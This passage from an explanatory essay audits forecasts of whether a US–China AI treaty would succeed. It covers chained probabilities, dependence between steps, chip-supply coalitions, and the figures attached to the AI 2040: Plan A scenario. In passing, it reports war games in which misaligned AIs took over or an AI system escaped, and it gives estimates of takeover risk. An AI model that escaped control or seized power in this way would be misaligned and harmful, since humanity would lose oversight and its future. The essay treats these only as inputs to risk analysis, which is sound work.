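| The game continues indefinitely | The first country to pass some level of AI capability could gain a lasting advantage, after which nobody could punish it |
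| Inspectors can verify compliance | A secret project can look like ordinary AI work or safety research until it passes that level |
| Pausing is rational | A country that pauses might lose everything to a secret rival, so it risks more regret than a country that races |
| Uncertainty favours caution | Neither country can establish that the other is honest, and both know that the other has reasons to cheat |

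The objection that some stages are not really required applies here, but the objection about middling probabilities does not. Cooperation needs only a high enough chance of another round, not a game that lasts forever. Coe and Vaynman's condition for an arms deal already includes the chance that secret arming succeeds. A decisive AI lead would raise the gain from cheating and make that condition harder to meet, but a deal would still be possible with good enough monitoring.

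The four objections also depend on one another. The author presents the third as holding even if compliance were verifiable, but it assumes, as the fourth does, that a country can never rule out secret cheating. If inspectors could reliably find dangerous projects, three of the four objections would weaken together. Suppose a reader thinks each objection has a 60 percent chance of being fatal to a pause. If the objections were independent, the chance that at least one was fatal would be 97 percent. If either all of them were fatal or none were, it would still be 60 percent.

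A commenter suggested that, instead of monitoring research, a treaty could ban advanced chip factories and giant data centres, which are much easier to see. The author agreed that such limits are easier to check but replied that the danger lies in what an AI system can do, and better algorithms might reach the dangerous level with less computing power. Computing needs fall threefold each year, so this is a serious objection to a fixed cap, but it is weaker against a treaty that also restricts research and can lower its cap.

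The third argument relies on minimax regret, the rule of choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between the result a decision-maker gets and the best they could have had. Suppose pausing is worth 10 and racing is worth 100 if all goes well. The largest regret from pausing is then 90. If racing is worth 0 at worst, its largest regret is 10, so the rule favours racing. If racing could instead cause a catastrophe worth −1,000, its largest regret is 1,010, and the rule favours pausing.

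In the essay's model, the winner gets a positive prize. The same commenter objected that a cheat who loses control of its AI loses too, and the author accepted that the prize would then be a lottery. Pausing is still not necessarily better, because if the rival will race regardless, a country that pauses may suffer the same catastrophe with no chance of the prize. The argument therefore depends on whether both governments fear the technology enough to stop together, which is not among the essay's four conditions. The author also tentatively suggests reducing racing by involving American and Chinese firms so closely in each other's work that neither country gets there first.

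### A stage that may be optional

Sceptics often treat universal membership as a required stage, because a country outside the treaty could build superintelligence while the members hold back. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a partial coalition could be enough if it controlled the supply of advanced chips. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most of these chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Three Korean and American companies make most of the specialised memory the chips need. A coalition that included China, the United States and their close allies could deny outsiders new chips, while the chips outsiders already owned wore out or became obsolete.

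This argument removes the need for every other country to join, but the United States and China still must. Suppose there is a 0.05 chance of near-universal adoption and a further 0.15 chance of a coalition that includes both powers and the main chip-producing countries but has significant gaps. If the remaining steps succeed with probability 0.30 under the near-universal treaty and 0.15 under the partial one, the total chance of success is 0.015 + 0.0225 = 0.0375. A forecaster who required near-universal membership would leave out the partial coalition and estimate only 0.015.

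The size of the second term depends on problems that the team acknowledges. Researchers could move to countries outside the coalition, and members could hide projects there. Outsiders could keep improving algorithms until they needed far fewer chips, though the team expects this to take many years for a country with little computing power. Companies in member states might lobby against rules that their foreign competitors could ignore.

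The proposed response to a dangerous project starts with sanctions and escalates to cyberattacks and the seizure or destruction of hardware. The team's precedents are mixed. North Korea left the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions, while other states repeatedly sabotaged Iran's programme. The team wants the treaty to be followed at least as well as the NPT, but also believes a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone. Four states have built nuclear weapons outside the NPT, and a treaty with that record would have failed by this standard. The coalition therefore has to be much better at restricting access to chips than the nuclear powers have been at restricting access to bomb material. The concentrated supply chain is a good reason to think it can be, but that advantage will shrink if China learns to make advanced chips before joining.

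### The same errors in forecasts of catastrophe

The people who want an AI treaty usually believe that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe without one, and their opponents often answer with a chain of stages. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. The reviewer used these probabilities:

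- Someone builds superintelligent agents: 0.9
- Ordinary training fails to align them: 0.3
- Better alignment methods fail too: 0.3
- People do not shut AI down after a near miss: 0.4
- The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone: 0.8

The product is 2.6 percent. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, accused the reviewer of the multiple-stage fallacy. The reviewer had anticipated the charge and replied that each number was conditional on the earlier stages. Harms answered that stating the condition is not enough if the forecaster then relies on a vague sense of uncertainty at each stage. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the numbers, especially the 70 percent chance that ordinary training produces safe AI, and the charge of fallacy does not settle who is right about them.

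Harms also objected that the chain leaves out other routes to disaster, such as deliberate misuse and a gradual loss of human control. The reviewer separately gave misuse an 8 percent chance. If misuse and misalignment did not overlap, their combined chance would be 10.6 percent, about four times the figure for misalignment alone. But advocates who keep adding routes can overestimate the total risk if they don't allow for overlap.

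Advocates can also make survival look unlikely by splitting it into stages. To mock careless estimates, Harms imagines someone who gives humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years and concludes that the chance of extinction is 63 percent. Which outcome looks improbable depends largely on which one the estimator divides into stages.

A fictional dialogue on LessWrong raises this problem for a central argument about AI risk. The argument is that methods that keep weak AI systems safe will have to work the first time on a system too powerful to correct, even though perhaps two dozen things will have changed. If each change had an independent 95 percent chance of causing no disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster altogether would be 29 percent. A 90 percent chance overall would require 99.6 percent for each change, which sounds absurdly confident.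 But the changes are not independent, because a method that works under several new conditions will probably work under others, just as image generators had to get hands, birds and colours right and succeeded.

One commenter replied that image generators had many chances to improve because a bad picture does little harm. This supports the pessimistic view better than the number of possible failures does. Dependence can also support pessimism, since one deep flaw might defeat every safety method at once. The argument therefore depends on whether developers can learn from failures before one becomes irreversible, which listing more changes does not show.

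Harms says the authors' pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions and not finding them. Such a view avoids the errors that come from multiplying probabilities, but it is harder for others to check than the reviewer's chain, where a critic can find the number that matters and change it.

It also reveals a problem for treaty forecasts. The reviewer's 60 percent chance of a shutdown after a near miss includes a worldwide ban, so the 2.6 percent estimate already assumes that something like a treaty will probably succeed. The other four numbers alone give a risk of 6.5 percent. A forecaster who used 2.6 percent as the risk with no restraint, then reduced it to allow for a treaty, would count the same ban twice.

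## Building and checking an estimate for an AI treaty

A forecaster can avoid most of these errors by working in a fixed order and writing down what each number is conditional on. The seven steps below produce the final figure for the running example. All the inputs are invented, so the figure is not evidence of what a real treaty would achieve. A forecaster can then apply the same checks to a published forecast, *AI 2040: Plan A*.

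### From a treaty text to a first product

The forecaster first specifies the treaty's text, the parties it needs and the dates, and keeps them the same for every link. The running example is a treaty with a design like that of Scher and colleagues, in force by the end of 2030, with the other links judged over its first five years. People often make the mistake of picturing a mild treaty when estimating adoption and a strict one when estimating effectiveness. The forecaster can check for this by deleting the most demanding clause, such as the training cap, and seeing which estimates change. If the effectiveness estimate falls but the adoption estimate stays the same, the two were based on different treaties.

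Next, before estimating compliance, the forecaster writes a short history of how the two governments came to accept the cap. Before estimating detection, the forecaster extends that history to explain why the parties are complying. Many people who skip this step call a number conditional but give the unconditional average anyway. A history that would fit a world without a treaty equally well is a sign of this mistake. The forecaster usually needs more than one history. In the running example, 120 of the 200 futures with a treaty follow a crisis and 80 do not, and the parties behave differently in each group.

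Because of that difference, the third step is to split the forecast into scenarios by common cause. The usual error is to leave out an important cause. To check for this, the forecaster can take one scenario and imagine learning that the parties had complied. If that news would still change the estimate for detection, another cause links compliance and detection, perhaps relations between Washington and Beijing, and the scenario needs to be divided again. The scenario values must also average back to the overall estimates. Otherwise, the forecaster has changed the inputs as well as the dependence. With the crisis and calm values used earlier, this step raises the chance of success from 0.025 to 0.053.

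### Other routes, and restraint without a treaty

The fourth step is to look for links that the treaty can do without. A forecaster has made an optional link compulsory if they can describe a future in which it fails and the treaty still works. Detection is such a link, because the rules also hold when nobody cheats. Suppose that a response to detected cheating works with probability 0.6 after a crisis and 0.3 in calm times. The formula for the chance that the rules hold then gives

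- Crisis: 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.896
- Calm: 0.425 + 0.575 × 0.425 × 0.3 = 0.498

Multiplying by adoption and effectiveness gives 0.60 × 0.896 × 0.60 = 0.323 after a crisis and 0.10 × 0.498 × 0.475 = 0.024 in calm times. Weighting each result by the chance of its scenario and adding them gives a total of 0.083.

The fifth step subtracts restraint that would have happened anyway. A forecaster can make the mistake of comparing the treaty with an all-out race they don't expect. One sign of this is a no-treaty scenario with no domestic regulation, no company slowing down by choice and no shortage of chips or power. If half the restraint would have happened without the treaty, the treaty's effect is 0.042.

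| Stage of the estimate | From crisis futures | From calm futures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average values multiplied | | | 0.025 |
| Crisis and calm separated | 0.046 | 0.007 | 0.053 |
| Rules can hold without good inspection | 0.065 | 0.019 | 0.083 |
| Half the restraint subtracted | 0.032 | 0.009 | 0.042 |

The share of restraint to subtract, because it would have happened without the treaty, may depend on the scenario, since frightened governments are more likely to hold back on their own. Suppose that share is 60 percent after a crisis and 20 percent in calm times. The treaty's effect is then 0.041, almost the same as before. A forecaster who averaged the two shares over all futures would subtract only 28 percent and get 0.060. That is too high because most of the treaty's success comes in crisis futures, so the crisis share should count for more.

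Turning 0.042 into a cut in risk also requires checking whether treaties are more likely in futures where AI is more dangerous. If the risk without restraint is 10 percent in every future, the treaty cuts it by about 0.4 percentage points. But a serious AI crisis would also be evidence that AI is dangerous. If the risk without restraint were 30 percent after a crisis and 5 percent otherwise, it would still average 10 percent, but the treaty would cut it by 1.0 point because treaties would tend to arise where there was more risk to remove.

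### Checking the product and reporting a range

In the sixth step, the forecaster compares the product with a direct estimate of the whole, which they should have written down before starting. Both must refer to the same event, in this case a treaty that comes into force and works, so the figure to compare is 0.083, before any subtraction.

Suppose the direct estimate was 0.02. If everything else stayed the same, the overall chance of adoption would have to be about 0.05 instead of 0.20 for the product to match it. The forecaster can then ask which adoption figure they would defend. A direct estimate of 0.30 would contradict the forecaster's own 0.20 for adoption. Forecasters may be tempted to adjust every link slightly until the product matches the direct estimate. If all the revisions go in the same direction and none has a new reason behind it, they have probably done this. The experiments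 on compound events suggest that neither figure deserves automatic trust.

Finally, the forecaster repeats the calculation under different assumptions about dependence. In every row below, the links keep the same average values.

| How the links depend on one another | Chance of success | After subtracting half |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis produces a hurried treaty with weak rules | 0.044 | 0.022 |
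| The links are independent | 0.059 | 0.030 |
| A crisis moves each link half as far from its average | 0.065 | 0.033 |
| Crisis and calm values as above | 0.083 | 0.042 |
| Only a crisis can produce a treaty | 0.108 | 0.054 |

The first row sets effectiveness at 0.20 after a crisis and 0.575 in calm times. The usual error at this step is to leave out a row like this. The error is easy to spot because every alternative in the range then comes out above the independent case. A fair report of this forecast would give about 4 percent, with a range of 2 to 5 percent depending on how the steps are related. Without any assumption about dependence, the figure could be anywhere from 0 to 10 percent.

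Dependence also matters less here than in the first calculation, because the links' tendency to succeed together helps less when fewer links have to succeed. Dependence more than doubled the product when the treaty needed all four links. With good inspection optional, it raises the estimate only from 0.059, which assumes independence, to 0.083.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time and letting the averages change as a result. Each of the middle rows replaces a crisis value with the corresponding calm value.

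| Change | Chance of success | After subtracting half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.083 | 0.042 |
| Chance of a crisis is 0.1 | 0.054 | 0.027 |
| Chance of a crisis is 0.4 | 0.143 | 0.072 |
| A crisis does not help adoption | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| A crisis does not help compliance | 0.069 | 0.035 |
| A crisis does not help detection | 0.080 | 0.040 |
| A crisis does not help effectiveness | 0.070 | 0.035 |
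| A crisis does not help the response to cheating | 0.080 | 0.040 |
| A crisis helps adoption only | 0.047 | 0.024 |

The chance of a crisis and its influence on adoption matter most. Raising the chance of a crisis by 10 percentage points raises the chance of success by about 3 points. The share of restraint that would have happened anyway is just as important. The treaty's effect would be 0.063 if that share were a quarter instead of a half, and 0.021 if it were three quarters.

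Adoption ranks first partly because the example gives it the widest range, from 0.10 to 0.60. Cutting each crisis value by a tenth in turn gives a more even comparison. The chance of success then falls to 0.077 if either adoption or effectiveness is cut, to 0.080 if compliance is cut, and hardly at all if detection is cut.

The table understates the value of inspectors because it holds compliance fixed and so leaves out deterrence. If a crisis failed to improve detection, and compliance therefore also stayed at its calm value, the chance of success would fall to 0.060 instead of 0.080. A forecaster who believes that one link causes another should change both together.

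### The three numbers attached to Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A* is useful to audit because it gives numbers and explains much of the basis for them. The AI Futures Project published the scenario in July 2026, and in it the United States and China make a deal in 2029. The team calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction, though one it considers "plausible enough to aim for". Daniel Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario "just sort of assumes" that the government follows the team's advice. Because the scenario assumes adoption, its later good outcomes are not evidence that governments would sign.

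Three figures circulate with the plan. The first two come from Kokotajlo's interview in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, and the third comes from Astral Codex Ten.

| Figure | What it measures | What it is conditional on |
|---|---|---|
| 5–20% | Chance that governments carry out Plan A "or something like it" | Nothing |
| About 15% | Chance of total catastrophe | Governments carry out Plan A |
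| 98.5% | Share of existing chips that the two governments could locate | They have agreed to search together |

The 5–20 percent range covers the authors' individual guesses, which Kokotajlo describes as "quick numbers that we each threw out". Hamamoto (2026), summarising the project's own comparison of plans in *What Is AI 2040?*, gives a range of 3–15 percent across five authors. The words "or something like it" may explain the difference, because they include weaker deals. *Plan A* invites further work on less desirable plans that may be easier to carry out, and a forecaster would have to decide whether those count.

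An estimate of the chance of adoption also needs to account for timing, or it will count deals that arrive too late to help. In the scenario, companies are on course to automate AI research fully in 2030 if nobody intervenes. Kokotajlo's own median estimate is the end of 2028, before the deal would start. This is one reason he now wishes the scenario had begun with American regulation and only then moved to a deal with China.

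A forecaster also cannot rebuild the 5–20 percent estimate by multiplying each government's average willingness. Kokotajlo guesses that the United States would be more reluctant because it is ahead, and that China will want a deal once it concludes that it cannot catch up. If so, a larger American lead would make China more willing to accept a treaty and the United States less willing. Suppose that a large and a small lead are equally likely. With a large lead, China would accept with probability 0.6 and the United States with probability 0.1. With a small lead, the probabilities would be 0.2 and 0.5. The averages, 0.4 and 0.3, multiply to 0.12, but the chance that both accept is 0.08.

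### Whether the numbers may be multiplied

In principle, the first two figures can be multiplied. If there is a 5–20 percent chance that governments carry out the plan, and an 85 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe when they do, the chance of both is 4–17 percent. This works only if both figures refer to the same plan, and they may not. Plan A requires companies to publish almost everything about how they train their models, which Kokotajlo considers probably the least likely part of the proposal. A deal without that requirement could still count as "something like" Plan A, but it would lose much of what is supposed to make the plan safe.

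The team has some evidence about such deals from its war games, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. About ten of roughly 100 games began with both governments already wanting something like Plan A, and these went much better on average than the rest. But in one of them, the players restricted computing power without the research transparency. They made little progress on safety, a new administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo recalls about two games ending this way. The players' choices reflect what they already believe, so the games are more useful for finding forgotten conditions than for estimating probabilities. If half the deals in the 5–20 percent range lacked research transparency and carried a 45 percent risk, the average risk would be 30 percent, twice the figure for Plan A proper.

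The 15 percent is also hard to reconcile with the team's other estimates. According to Hamamoto, its members individually give Plan A a 70–81 percent chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI, which leaves a 19–30 percent chance of one. Total catastrophe should be at least as likely as takeover, unless some takeovers fall short of catastrophe. But Kokotajlo said that "different people have different answers", and the estimates may also assume different conditions. The takeover estimates are for plans that governments attempt from early 2029, so they presumably include attempts that fail.

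The 98.5 percent is a share of chips, not a probability, so it should not be multiplied by anything. Entering 0.985 as the detection link in the running example would nearly double the first product, from 0.025 to 0.049. Other figures for the plan look similar but measure different things. 80,000 Hours reports that about 99 percent of the computing power useful for AI is in large data centres. As Hamamoto describes the scenario, each government is confident after a year that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent.

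The chip figure does help indirectly, through breakout time. The team calculates, according to Astral Codex Ten, that a project using the missing 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Suppose inspectors have only a 2 percent chance of finding the project each month and other governments need three months to respond. The inspectors would have a 91 percent chance of finding it in time if it needed ten years, but only a 17 percent chance if it needed one. The decade estimate applies only while the rest of the world's chips remain under inspection, so it is a poor guide to how long a government would need if it left the deal and took over the data centres on its own territory.

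If many smuggled chips were missing, both detection and adoption would be less likely, so the two estimates shouldn't be treated as independent. Kokotajlo worries that Beijing may not know where all the smuggled chips in China are. In that case, it couldn't prove that it had no secret project, even if it wanted a deal, and Washington might refuse to sign.

### The risk without a deal

To estimate the plan's benefit, a forecaster needs not only the three numbers but also the risk in the same futures if the two governments had not made the deal. Hamamoto reports estimates by Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, of the chance of avoiding takeover under several courses the United States might take. The table converts these chances into risks of takeover.

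| Course | Risk of misaligned takeover | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A: verified slowdown with China | 28% | 3–15% |
| Plan B: sabotage China's programme and use the lead for safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| Plan C+: slow American companies by regulation | 55% | 8–25% |
| Plan C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 60% | 10–20% |
| Plan D: race | 75% | 25–50% |

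Plan A cuts the risk by 47 percentage points compared with an outright race, but a race is only the most likely of the alternatives. Weighting Plans B to D by the midpoints of the authors' odds gives a risk of about 65 percent without a deal, which reduces Plan A's cut to 37 points. With a 5–20 percent chance of adoption, the expected reduction is about 2 to 7 points.

Even this may be too generous, because governments frightened enough to accept Plan A would probably have done something without it. If they would have regulated AI domestically (Plan C+), Plan A cuts the risk by 27 points. But whatever frightened them might also show that AI is more dangerous than Lifland's averages suggest, which would leave more risk to remove. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise figures, but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

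The authors disagree much more about the world without a deal than about the world with one. Their estimates of takeover risk span 11 points under Plan A and 45 points under a race, from Ryan Greenblatt's 45 percent to Kokotajlo's 90 percent. Someone who combined Kokotajlo's 15 percent risk under Plan A with Greenblatt's risk under a race would get a benefit of 30 points, while Kokotajlo's own figures give 75. The benefit therefore has to be calculated separately for each author before the results are combined.

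The no-deal figures also help to test the 15 percent. If that figure already includes the team's 48 percent chance that the deal collapses or is seriously impaired within ten years, at most 31 percent of those breakdowns can end in catastrophe, even if the plan never fails in any other way. Kokotajlo thinks another failure is more likely, in which regulators approve an AI system they wrongly believe is safe, and allowing for it lowers that limit further. A share that low is possible, because an impaired deal might not lead to a race and safety research would have advanced by then. But if the 15 percent applies only while the deal holds, and breakdowns carry the same 75 percent risk as Lifland's race, the overall risk under the plan is 0.52 × 0.15 + 0.48 × 0.75, or about 44 percent.

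A breakdown could be worse than never having made the deal. Tom Davidson objects that Plan A piles up "dry tinder", computing power that governments could quickly redirect to a race. Kokotajlo agrees that progress that would have taken a year in 2029 might take only a month in 2033. To address this, the plan would make the new data centres easy for the rival to destroy, and Kokotajlo expects that a breakdown would then leave the world no worse off than if there had been no deal.

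In the running example so far, a failed treaty does no harm. The treaty's rules fail to hold in about 53 of the 200 futures with a treaty. If each of those failures raised the unrestrained risk by a fifth, the treaty's effect would fall from 0.042 to about 0.031.

### What other forecasts count as an agreement

Many of Plan A's details are replaceable, but some reactions treat them all as required steps. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, whose first thought was that "too many low probability things have to go right". Hobbhahn then rejected the inference that the plan was unrealistic, and saw the many conditions as a sign of how hard the problem is. One replaceable detail is that China builds new data centres in Canada, where the United States could seize them in a crisis. When one critic doubted that Canadian voters would accept this, Kokotajlo suggested picking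 another country or using remote kill switches. Greenblatt says the plan can survive partial or lower-quality implementation because verification and strong transparency provide most of the benefit. An auditor should multiply the probabilities of only those steps that every successful version needs.

Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks that attempting it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut development down entirely, a course that "has a shot". The comparison that gives Plan A a 3–15 percent chance counts a shutdown separately, under "Other", so the chance of any serious agreement between the United States and China must be higher.

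The war games suggest how much the definition of success matters. In a minority of them, the United States and China agreed to shut down AI, often after an AI system had escaped, but by then it was usually too late. All of these games would count as successes if the forecast were only about whether the two governments reached an agreement, but most would count as failures if it were about risk.

| Forecast | What counts as success | Conditional on | Figure |
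|---|---|---|---|
| Guest, 2023 | Serious negotiations | Alarm and an active campaign | About 40% |
| Plan A authors, comparison of plans | Plan A happens | Nothing | 3–15% |
| Plan A authors, interview | Plan A or something like it happens | Nothing | 5–20% |
| Lifland | No misaligned takeover | Governments attempt Plan A from 2029 | 72% |
| Lifland | A great future | Governments attempt Plan A from 2029 | 42% |

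These figures are consistent, although in a headline the first could look eight times as hopeful as the low end of the third. The last two differ because a treaty can prevent a takeover and still leave a bad outcome. In one game, the AIs were aligned, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with the Chinese leader.

Prediction markets could add an independent estimate, mostly of the adoption link. A market needs a question that a judge can settle by a deadline, such as whether the United States and China will have signed binding limits on training by a given date. The exact wording would matter. A question about any "AI agreement" might resolve yes because of an incident hotline, and one that required ratification could resolve no even if both governments were already following the rules. Effectiveness is much harder for a market to estimate, because a trader who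 correctly bet on an extinction-level catastrophe could never collect.
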